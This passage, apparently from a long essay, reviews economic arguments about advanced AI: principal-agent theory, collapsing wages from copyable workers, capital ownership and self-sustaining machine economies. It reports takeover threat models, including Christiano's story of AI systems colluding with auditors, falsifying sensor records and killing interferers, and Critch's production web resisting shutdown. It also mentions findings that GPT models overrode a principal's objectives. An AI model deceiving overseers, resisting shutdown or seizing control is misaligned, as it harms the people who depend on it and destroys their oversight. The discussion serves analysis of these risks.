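If every dollar figure doubles, the owner keeps $120 and the manager's rent is $20. Hanson found it plausible that AI would work this way, with bigger gains for people and proportionally bigger losses to their agents. As he read Christiano, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the gains that people ended up far worse off than if they had never used AI. Economists had found many things that make agency harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but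 they had not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. They usually model agents as perfect reasoners, and the losses are still modest.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom. He found it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers. He thought the burden of argument lay with anyone who believed AI would be radically different. Even if AI was radically different, he saw no case for working on the problem so far in advance. That last point is separate from his economic argument and relied on his view, which he gave to AI Impacts that September, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

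### What the models leave out

In February 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a review of this literature, for which they consulted several economists as well as Hanson and Christiano. They concluded that the literature did not contradict Christiano's scenario but was not very informative about it.

One reason is that the models usually make the principal perfectly rational too. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Rohin Shah had made a related point in reply to Hanson. A perfectly rational principal can always decline to delegate, so delegation can never leave her worse off. The owner in the example would refuse any contract on which she expected to lose money. Such a model can't produce a catastrophe, however clever the agent is. Hanson answered that a few models do pair a limited principal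 with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't show huge rents. He wanted people who thought a gap in intelligence caused large agency problems to show him a model in which it did.

The models also tend to assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the manager can cut a corner that raises the chance of success to 95 per cent, costs him the same $10, and does $1,000 of damage after he has been paid. With the $25 bonus he now expects to come out $13.75 ahead instead of $10, so he cuts the corner. An owner who knew about it would have written a different contract. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that models with an unaware principal are easy to write, and that their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, which may be why economists pay them little attention. He warned against concluding from the literature that such outcomes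 can't happen. This gap matters most for the picture associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, in which a system finds a catastrophic plan that nobody foresaw. The modeller has to assume whether such plans exist and whether people would spot them.

Most of the models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. The researcher Stuart Armstrong responded to Hanson's example of a young monarch with historical cases. Richard III deposed the boy king Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. These cases show that agents sometimes ruin their principals when nothing restrains them, but not that cleverer agents do it more often. As one commenter pointed out, showing that would require comparing how often advisers depose children with how often they depose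 adults.

Carlier and Davidson thought people would quickly stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. This prediction is reasonable if the systems break agreements early and openly, but Christiano's influence-seekers behave well until nobody can punish them.

The theory can still help estimate how large the rents might be. They tend to be higher for complex tasks that are hard to monitor and lower when agents face competition. AI systems are easy to copy, so each might face many rivals for its job. But the results depend on the details of each model, and Carlier and Davidson doubted any general answer existed for AI. Hanson replied that people can make this complaint about any theory. He also said he had never called the literature strong evidence, only a reason to put the burden of argument on the other side. That defence is fair, but it makes his objection much weaker. Economists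 have hardly studied agents who are much more capable than their principals, so their failure to find a problem there is not very informative.

Other researchers have used the same theory to make the opposite case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract that can't cover every situation, which is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the objectives of the person they were acting for. This shows that the conflict of interest exists, but comparing two models can't show whether it gets worse as AI improves. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the approach to AI systems that delegate to one another and may secretly pursue their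 own goals.

### Richer, but with less of the power

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not need unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and people would no longer be the only superpower. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The serious loss comes later, when the AI systems use what they have earned. Agency theory doesn't cover that loss, just as, in Carlier and Davidson's example, it isn't an agency rent when an agent spends its wages on a gun and later shoots the principal.

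Christiano had made a similar point in a 2019 reply to Hanson's post, where he wrote that the outcome he feared was not very different from AI systems saving money and coming to control most capital. Hanson told AI Impacts that September that the reply had left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of Christiano's essay. He now took Christiano to be worried about the redistribution of wealth, and didn't see why AI would redistribute more of it than other big changes. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's original reading was reasonable, and the police example supports it, since a department that hides crime from the city it serves is a plain case of agency failure. Hanson also doubted that the rents would stay with the machines, because most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and AI systems will have owners too.

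Christiano had a better answer to the example of the young monarch. If a neighboring king gets much smarter advisers, the child has to rely more on her own advisers and give them more power to keep up, until the rivalry between the kingdoms is too complicated for her to follow. Hiring good advisers is still the right choice for each ruler, but both can lose control. Competition contributes to that loss of control, and agency theory, with its single principal and agent, leaves it out. Hanson again asked for a model that showed this effect.

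*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how this might happen in a society that takes monitoring seriously. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the objective that developers reward is the one they want. Every system in the story does what its training rewarded, which is to produce results that people will judge to be good in hindsight. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond by penalising any fraud that later comes to light and adding more cameras and audits. Eventually machines build the cameras and run the audits, and automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. People could still switch everything off, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI. In the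 end the machines take over the sensors, make the records show that everything is going perfectly, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

Christiano deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so the story isn't a forecast. It assumes that about three years pass between the world becoming somewhat strange and AI transforming it completely. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He published the story after reading a similar one by Andrew Critch, which puts more of the blame on coordination failures. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said people might not be able to reverse course once they had handed their work to 100 billion AI "employees", because they would have no other way of getting it done and the employees could stop them from taking it back.

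Hanson had long accepted that machines might come to do nearly all the work and own much of the wealth, and he did not think this had to be a disaster. In "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post, he compared people in such a future to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who obey the law and respect their property. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that protected people, he thought, people could live comfortably for a long time, although they would no longer be central. Christiano cared about humanity's share of influence over the future as well as its comfort, so he would consider even a pleasant retirement a great loss. He also thought property rights were less secure than Hanson did, especially in space, where they barely exist.

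Competition among machines doesn't settle either disagreement. In 2002, Bostrom had already distinguished competition with secure property rights from competition without them. Hanson expected roughly the kind with secure property rights and was content with it. To argue that his competitive economy would lead to catastrophe, one has to argue that the law will stop protecting people, or that it would be a catastrophe for people to have only a small share of the future.

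## Workers who can be copied: from emulation wages to AI labour

Hanson could accept a future in which people own only a small share of the world because he expected that share to be worth a great deal. His reasons go back to an argument he first published in 1994, in which he predicted that copying workers would cause wages to collapse and make people who own capital very rich.

A firm that wants another good lawyer today has to hire one away from somebody else or wait years while one trains. If the lawyer is an emulation, or "em", the firm can rent more hardware and run a second copy. The firm and its competitors will keep adding copies as long as another lawyer would bring in more than the hardware costs. Each extra lawyer adds less than the one before, so the wage falls until it just covers the cost of running one more. In the fuller version of this rule that Hanson gave Gizmodo, the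 wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for it.

Suppose a worker earns $100,000 a year and an equally good copy costs $5,000 a year to run. Suppose also that output varies with labour to the power 0.6, and that the amount of capital, such as buildings and machinery, is fixed. The marginal product of labour, which is what one more worker adds, then varies with labour to the power −0.4. For it to fall twentyfold, from $100,000 to $5,000, the workforce has to grow by a factor of

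20^(1/0.4) = 20^2.5 ≈ 1,800.

Total output rises about 89-fold. Labour still receives 60 per cent of it, but nearly all of that now pays for hardware. The other 40 per cent goes to the owners of capital, whose income rises from about $67,000 per original worker to about $6 million. The annual income of a worker who owned an average share of the capital therefore rises from $167,000 to about $6 million, despite a 95 per cent fall in their wage, while that of a worker who owned no capital falls from $100,000 to $5,000.

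More capital raises the wage only temporarily. If the buildings and machinery double, each worker becomes more productive at first, and firms respond by running more copies. With constant returns to scale, they stop when there are twice as many copies as before and the wage is back at $5,000. People who can do only what the copies do earn the same. Their wage stays higher only until factories build enough hardware to run the extra copies.

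### Why a few willing workers are enough

An emulation behaves like a person, so it might refuse to be copied. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) considers an uploaded contract lawyer who is offered payment for a copy of herself. She might accept if she thought the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money to buy its own brain and body, then repay the loan from its wages.

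Most uploads might turn such offers down, but a few willing ones could keep copying themselves until the wage fell to the lowest that any of them would accept. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one upload. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people who valued life even when it was hard, since they were the most likely to repay. Hanson didn't expect the copies to become as poor as possible, because uploads who copied themselves just for company would lose out in the long run to those who invested well. But competition would remove any spending that didn't raise long-term productivity, which is also what happens to the hobbyists in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

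### Hanson's growth model

In 2001 Hanson built the argument into a standard growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. The paper covers AI as well as emulations. Output *Y* is given by

*Y* = *A L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ,

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. The human population and technology grow at fixed rates, and computers get cheaper much faster than other things. Investors require a constant rate of interest. New capital is ready for use at once and never wears out. Finally, the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

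While people are cheaper than intelligent machines, nobody builds the machines, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build intelligent machines until such a machine earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson set the exponents at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He assumed that the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology by 1 per cent, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 per cent a year. Before intelligent machines, the economy grows each year by

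(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 per cent.

Afterwards, machines supply the labour, so labour's exponent joins that of computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 per cent.

The economy used to double every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months. Births no longer limit the number of workers, and the technology that improves fastest now performs most of the labour.

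In a more realistic version, people's advantage over computers varies from job to job, and computers take over the jobs where it is smallest. Each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that replaces one worker raises the productivity of everyone in the remaining human jobs. Wages can therefore rise for a long time before they fall. They eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if people's advantage has an upper limit, but can rise indefinitely if it has no limit and grows quickly enough from one job to the next. Machines could go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in only four years if output per person grew by 22 per cent a year and people's advantage were only three times greater in a job three quarters of the way up the range than in one a quarter of the way up.

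Hanson noted that people's incomes could rise rapidly while their wages fell if they kept a constant fraction of all capital, but the model includes no mechanism that would keep that fraction constant.

### A race between automation and saving

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also arrived at two possible outcomes, but by different reasoning. They divided human work into very small tasks and ranked them by complexity, which they suggested measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs to perform them. A rising threshold separates the tasks machines can do from those that still require people. If human tasks can be unlimitedly complex, some always remain above the threshold, but if their complexity has a limit, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines can eventually do them all.

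In this model, human labour stays scarce as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where *K*/*L* is capital per worker and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital per worker, labour loses its scarcity once machines can do ten elevenths of the tasks. One more worker is then worth exactly as much as one more unit of capital. The fall can be sudden. In an illustration with ten units of capital and tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Saving pushes the other way, since more capital makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

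| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | They keep rising as output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
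| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. The bout of automation shows that a collapse in wages would not prove that machines could do all human work.

### Is anything else scarce?

Wages keep falling with computer prices in Hanson's model, but in Korinek and Suh's model they stop at a fixed level because capital doesn't get cheaper. Restrepo (2025) was more optimistic, and argued in *We Won't be Missed* that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before.

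Restrepo distinguished "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which needn't expand for the economy to keep growing. As computing resources grow without limit, machines come to do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it. A person's wage in that work then equals the value of the computing resources needed to replace them. The wage stays at that level while the economy grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cited estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all today's computers, and up to 10^54 for computers in the distant future. On these figures, the world's eight billion brains still have at least tens of thousands of times the capacity of its computers, but would eventually supply a negligible fraction of total computing capacity.

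Restrepo argued that total wages needn't fall by imagining some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before AGI arrived. In an efficient economy, this move can't raise total output, so the workers must already contribute at least as much in the economy with AGI as they would in the zone, and competition pays them what they contribute. The argument protects workers' total wages, but individuals can still lose. When machines learn the last task that requires a scarce skill, workers with that skill lose the wage premium it earned them.

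The argument also assumes that computing resources and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone need land to grow food, they have to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo replied that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he wrote, the total of wages and income from land would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But a worker who rents a home and owns no land would receive none of the income from land.

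Korinek and Suh tested the same assumption by adding a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of output. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, although some tasks always require people. Hanson's diminishing returns have a similar effect. Much of the disagreement between the models is therefore about whether anything besides workers and machines is scarce. In a recent survey, Trammell and Korinek likewise concluded that full automation might raise or lower wages, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Earth's supply of land is fixed, which supports the pessimistic models, but nobody knows how far machines could reduce the need for it.

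Korinek had earlier considered an extreme case, in which AI systems operate for themselves and people don't own them. He described it as a Malthusian race, after Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations grow until scarce resources stop them. Raising a child takes about as much food and housing as it ever did, while the cost of adding another AI system keeps falling. At first people benefit, because the machines are productive and mostly need things like silicon that people hardly use. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because many people might decide they can't afford children. One remedy would be to give people land and permanent rights to a flow of energy, and to forbid them to sell either. Korinek thought people would be tempted to sell, because the machines could outbid any human buyer and might be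 more patient.

### Comparative advantage and human company

Some economists expect trade to protect people even if machines are better at everything. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discussed the hope that an AGI would trade with people for this reason, even if people were like ants beside it.

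The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't keep wages above any particular level. Suppose $5,000 of hardware can draft 100 contracts or teach 50 courses a year, while a person can draft 20 contracts or teach 40 courses. The machine is better at both, but the person has a comparative advantage in teaching. If firms can always add hardware at the same cost, competition brings the price of a course down to $100. The person teaches 40 courses and earns $4,000, which is more than the $1,000 they would earn drafting contracts but may not be enough to live on. Restrepo added that a very large trading partner doesn't have to specialise fully. It produces both goods and sets their relative price.

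Other optimists question whether machines will ever be perfect substitutes for people. *What About the Horses* rejects comparisons like Bostrom's between workers and horses. It argues that engines could replace horses completely, that people can use new technology and horses can't, and that people will own the AI systems and spend some of the gains on services from other people.

Hanson had allowed for such spending in 2001. If a human waiter is a mark of status, a machine cannot substitute for one, and wages for that work can rise with the whole economy. In his example, an exclusively human share of 5 per cent lengthens the economy's doubling time only from 18 months to 27. Korinek and Suh found that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

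Restrepo doubted that the preference would be so strong. He asked whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". If enough computing power can make up for the missing touch, its cost puts a ceiling on the human wage. His example is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for waiters or priests, whose human presence may be much of what people want. Customers also need money to support such jobs, and once most wages have collapsed, whether they have it depends on who owns the machines.

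### Can people live on their capital?

In 2016, a reviewer of *The Age of Em* at the economics site Econlib complained that lurid phrases about humans being "sidelined" hid a very optimistic forecast for them.

Hanson's 1994 article had made this prosperity conditional on most people holding a mixture of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and on a large part of the uploads' wages going towards repaying those loans. Under those conditions, Hanson wrote, "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised readers to diversify, and even to look for ways to sell part of their future wages for other assets. He also wrote that anyone unwilling to be copied should expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", with descendants who own a declining fraction of total wealth. Hanson's scenario didn't depend on the 2001 model's simplifying assumption of a constant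 fraction of capital, because a family whose share of the economy halves while the economy grows a hundredfold is still fifty times richer.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed the stronger claim that people who own all the capital at the start will also stay in charge. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares them to the landowning aristocracies of the pre-industrial world. The aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution created an enormous demand for investment, yet they became minor players within one or two centuries.

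Beren thought this happened partly because the valuable assets changed. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and owning the old assets could make it harder to move into the new ones. Spreading investments across the economy wouldn't have solved the problem, because most growth came from new firms, and many of them needed little outside money. Even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up. Landlords could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They didn't know what a factory would earn on the same site, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Beren expected AI agents in a new economy to keep some of the gains in the same way and reinvest them.

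Small losses of this kind accumulate. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of their share in each round of growth, they are down to half after 69 rounds. Beren thought they would probably keep less than 50 per cent each round, which would leave them with less than 1 per cent after seven. They may still get richer, because the economy is growing. Owners who keep 90 per cent of their share in each of ten doublings of the economy end up with 35 per cent of it and about 360 times their original wealth. Beren expected most people to live better than they do now, during a transition lasting many decades or even centuries, and thought their political power would outlast their economic power. He and Hanson therefore largely agreed about living standards, but Beren wanted to prevent people from giving up control over the long-term future.

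Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed the historical example in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. One observed that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counted only the survivors and left out the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the many landowners who lost their estates to revolution or land reform. One reader asked for figures on what became of the typical aristocrat, but nobody had any, so the example is suggestive at best.

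The analogy also has a gap. Industrialists were people who could own property, so humanity as a whole lost nothing when wealth passed to them from the landowners. AI systems can't legally own anything at present, as one LessWrong reader pointed out. If the gains go to human founders instead, some people become much richer than others but the human share doesn't shrink. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a different argument, that after AGI everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and earn the same return on capital, so today's inequalities in relative wealth will last for ever.

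Beren's last reason applies even if machines own nothing. Shareholders already have little control over the managers of companies they own, because managers know more and care more about the one company. If AI systems manage the companies, and are also faster and cleverer than the shareholders, people could lose control while still legally owning them. This is the most convincing of Beren's arguments, but it depends on whether the systems are aligned. Another LessWrong reply pointed out that owners with fully loyal AI managers would have neither an information gap nor a conflict of interest. They would be like an aristocracy that owned a given share of the capital and had the same share of the industrialists working devotedly to enrich it.

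Both sides assume that property law survives. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson thought it contradictory to imagine both AI that can do everything and stable property rights. Hanson had already offered an answer in 1994, arguing that groups who could seize power rarely do so when they are well mixed into society. Short people don't rise up and kill tall people, because some of their best friends are tall and because another group, such as blond people, might be next. He therefore recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with everyone else, and thought it could be especially unwise to treat them as property.

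### What depends on a human mind

Hanson expected emulations to arrive first, and they did not, but the wage mechanism works with any workers that firms can copy cheaply and that do the job as well as a person. The trained parameters of an AI model cost very little to duplicate, and one expensive training run can serve any number of copies, just as an em's education does under Hanson's rule. An emulation can do a person's mental work by definition, because it is a copy of a person, but researchers have to establish job by job whether an AI can. Korinek and Suh's threshold describes this situation better than a single date on which copying begins.

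Other parts of Hanson's picture require human-like minds. A program with no preferences about being copied would not face the lawyer's decision about whether her copy's life would be worth living. Such programs also have no counterpart to the clans of copies, their loyalties, or the selection of people who value life even when it is hard. Another Econlib piece argued that even emulations would differ less from robots than Hanson thought, since employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. Hanson's hope for peace through friendship is harder to apply to AI, because it relies on uploads having the same social attachments as the people around them.

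Ownership also changes. Willing uploads compete with one another to be copied, which lowers their wages to the cost of hardware. A company that owns the only good AI model can charge much more than the model costs to run, until a rival offers something similar. In the meantime, the ceiling on workers' wages is higher, and the company keeps the difference between the model's price and its running cost. Hanson's 2001 model works equally well whether intelligent machines repay their own debts out of wages or belong directly to investors. For Beren the distinction is crucial, because machines that keep their earnings can become owners themselves. He wanted to forbid AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he saw little commercial reason to build them deliberately. But he expected economic pressure to gradually give AI systems more autonomy.

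## Production that no longer needs people: from grey goo to the production web

Hanson's ems and the AI agents that worried Beren both sell their work to somebody. An economy could go further and consist of machines that make things only for other machines, with no human workers, owners or customers. Drexler described a closed loop of this kind at the molecular scale in 1986. Scott Alexander imagined one formed by companies in 2016, and Andrew Critch based several stories of human extinction on the same idea in 2021.

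### Drexler's replicator

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprinted Drexler's original calculation of how quickly an assembler could copy itself. The basic assembler is a box of about a million atoms, with a stubby arm that follows instructions on a molecular tape. To copy itself, it would also need a few more arms, machinery to process raw chemicals and a simple computer, for a total of less than 150 million atoms. Drexler allowed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, about as fast as the quickest enzymes work, the machine would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes.

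One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy makes copies too, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds, and after ten hours there are

2^36 ≈ 69 billion.

If they are mostly carbon, together they weigh little more than a milligram. After about 66 doublings, which take 18 hours, they weigh a ton.

The "grey goo" that made Drexler's *Engines of Creation* notorious consists of machines that turn chemicals and energy into more machines. They have no customers, and they would harm people simply by using what living things need. Drexler imagined artificial plants with inedible leaves that crowd out real plants, and artificial bacteria that spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days.

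Drexler and Chris Phoenix made the case for factories without self-copying machines in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition, which still worried him after he had set aside the accident scenario. Under his safer design, factories can still multiply as a group, so machines would still be producing more machines.

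### Steel and mining robots

Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he described as loosely inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, begins with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the world, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and a mother uses the car to drive her child to football. The company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. An automated fund buys the shares. Eventually the company stops supplying families and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change is profitable. An economy of such companies could dig mines, lay railways and even settle other planets, and the statistics would show healthy growth, but nobody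 would benefit.

Alexander's simplest case has only two companies: one uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts the other's product instead of money, so they could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots.

Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on how much each machine produces before it wears out. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 15. The loop then grows by half in every cycle. If the robot mines enough for only 8 tonnes, the loop shrinks unless somebody outside supports it. Suppose the owners of the first loop give 5 of every 15 tonnes to people who have nothing useful to offer in return. The remaining 10 tonnes replace the worn-out robot and the loop stays the same size, while a rival loop whose owners give nothing away grows to 58 times that size in ten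 cycles. Competition can therefore favour production that serves nobody, but it does so strongly only when serving people takes a large share of output. If the owners gave away 1 per cent of their steel, their loop would be about 10 per cent smaller than its rival after the same ten cycles.

Alexander himself doubted that a loop like this would form. He argued that the first companies had to sell to people because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but every company in the chain would still depend on human demand somewhere along it. A loop that served no one would have no such demand, so nobody would finance it. He thought ownership also traced back to people. An automated fund might invest in another automated fund, but people supplied the original money. A philanthropist might endow an automated charity to support mathematics for ever,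 but the charity would influence the economy only in proportion to its wealth.

That left accidents, such as the one Alexander cited in which two pricing programs reacted to each other and pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worried about long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine could end up doing something no consumer wants. Some investors were already considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London to gain a fraction of a second in trading, and he wasn't sure whose needs those would serve.

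His objection is a better account of how companies start than of how they continue. A company that began by serving people can later find better customers, and if people lose their wages, those customers may be machines. But he was right that people start out owning everything, so a closed loop of production could exclude them only if they lost control of their property as well as their jobs.

Alexander also wrote that companies gain efficiency every time they eliminate people, and he expected employers to drug and alter ems until they thought only about the task in front of them. In *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argued that breaks make workers more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. He thought it made more sense to adapt these traits than to discard them, since they had helped our ancestors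 compete. This is a good argument about ems, which begin as copies of people, but it is much less reassuring about software that never had those traits.

Alexander thought an ascended economy might be very pleasant for the first few years, especially if every citizen received shares in it, but that it would become hard to regulate. Companies already look for loopholes in any rule that costs them money, and superintelligent companies would find more. He imagined a ride-hailing program that keeps a little of each fare and uses it to pay whoever supplies its computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it could not stop the program without arresting every driver and passenger. Controlling companies would then become the same problem as aligning AI. Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would take off in a laboratory before anyone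 had built an economy around it.

### Critch's story

Critch thought a closed loop could form even though nobody wants one. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how this might happen.

The story begins with several technology companies selling a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly, and even settle quarrels. The software spreads through almost every industry, and firms that don't make heavy use of it fall behind.

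The most automated firms also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything from the right materials. Together they make everything they need, and Critch calls the result a "production web". One of the firms develops an engineering assistant, which can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots do nearly all the work in the web, and the former employees have retired on generous terms.

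Each firm in the web roughly aims to maximise production in its sector, but its exact objective is encoded in a large, opaque set of parameters that its developers tuned during the early boom. People get plenty of cheap goods. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail they used to follow. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. The courts can't help because American competition law mainly covers harm to consumers, who are doing very well.

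By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until no one survives.

### What stays the same when the details change

Critch then retold the story with different details, and all the variants end in extinction. In one variant, the first product is a coding assistant, and software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against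 the firms and everyone who depends on them.

Critch called the common element a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning a process among many agents that tends to run its course no matter which of them carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. If you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold that friend back.

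Such a process usually persists because some control loop corrects departures from it, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. In the production web, the control loop is competition. Suppose a firm has a perfectly loyal AI manager, but its owners insist on approving every large contract in person. Suppliers that want an answer within the hour go elsewhere, and the firm loses market share to competitors that don't wait for their owners. The owners can give up the rule or accept a smaller business. Either way, people approve fewer of the economy's contracts. Aligning the firm's AI keeps it from betraying the owners but doesn't reduce the competitive pressure on them to stop approving contracts themselves.

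Critch applied the same idea to war, imagining two countries that build systems to detect attacks and promise to retaliate with everything they have. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other, human officers have public orders to act on what the systems report. In both versions, a false alarm kills everyone. More reliable detectors would make a false alarm less likely, but the danger also comes from the countries' reliance on threats.

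He did not think looking at processes should replace looking at agents, and compared the two views to biology and chemistry as accounts of the body. Looking at agents suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against harming people, while looking at processes suggests reducing competitive pressure or finding more cooperative ways to trade. He also did not think every robust process is harmful. He praised a proposal for companies to compete at providing good regulation, and the habits that let some organisations run dangerous technology for years with few accidents.

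The variants illustrate this definition well, but they are weak evidence that the real economy fits it. Critch changed which jobs software takes first and how the banks respond, but he kept competition equally strong and government equally ineffective, and a proper test of robustness would vary those two things. The variant with stricter reporting comes closest, but there Critch stipulated that the rules fail because countries undercut one another. Countries sometimes do this, but they also sometimes agree on minimum standards, and he acknowledged research showing that competition can raise regulation as well as lower it.

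Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some way for traits to persist, and differences in how widely they spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that customers and employers prefer. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that gain influence and put their own spread ahead of human interests, even if most developers meant well. The argument supplies the mechanism behind Critch's control loop, but it doesn't show that selfish systems will win. People do the selecting, at least at first, and they can select for traits they want, as they do when they breed dogs for friendliness. Hendrycks's result follows only if buyers can't recognise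 the harmful traits or would lose too much by refusing them.

### How fast a loop can grow

Critch also wrote a fast version of the story about decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that hold money and make contracts without a human manager. A company releases free bargaining software on day 1. By day 150, these organisations deal with almost every major company. One of them hires 100,000 carpenters to build 10,000 free houses a day and later gives homeowners cars and yachts, so hardly anyone wants to stop it. In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid war with each other, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors.

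Each of these factories produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. If new factories start work the day after they are built, the number multiplies by six every day. One factory becomes 69 billion after

ln(6.9 × 10^10) / ln 6 ≈ 14 days.

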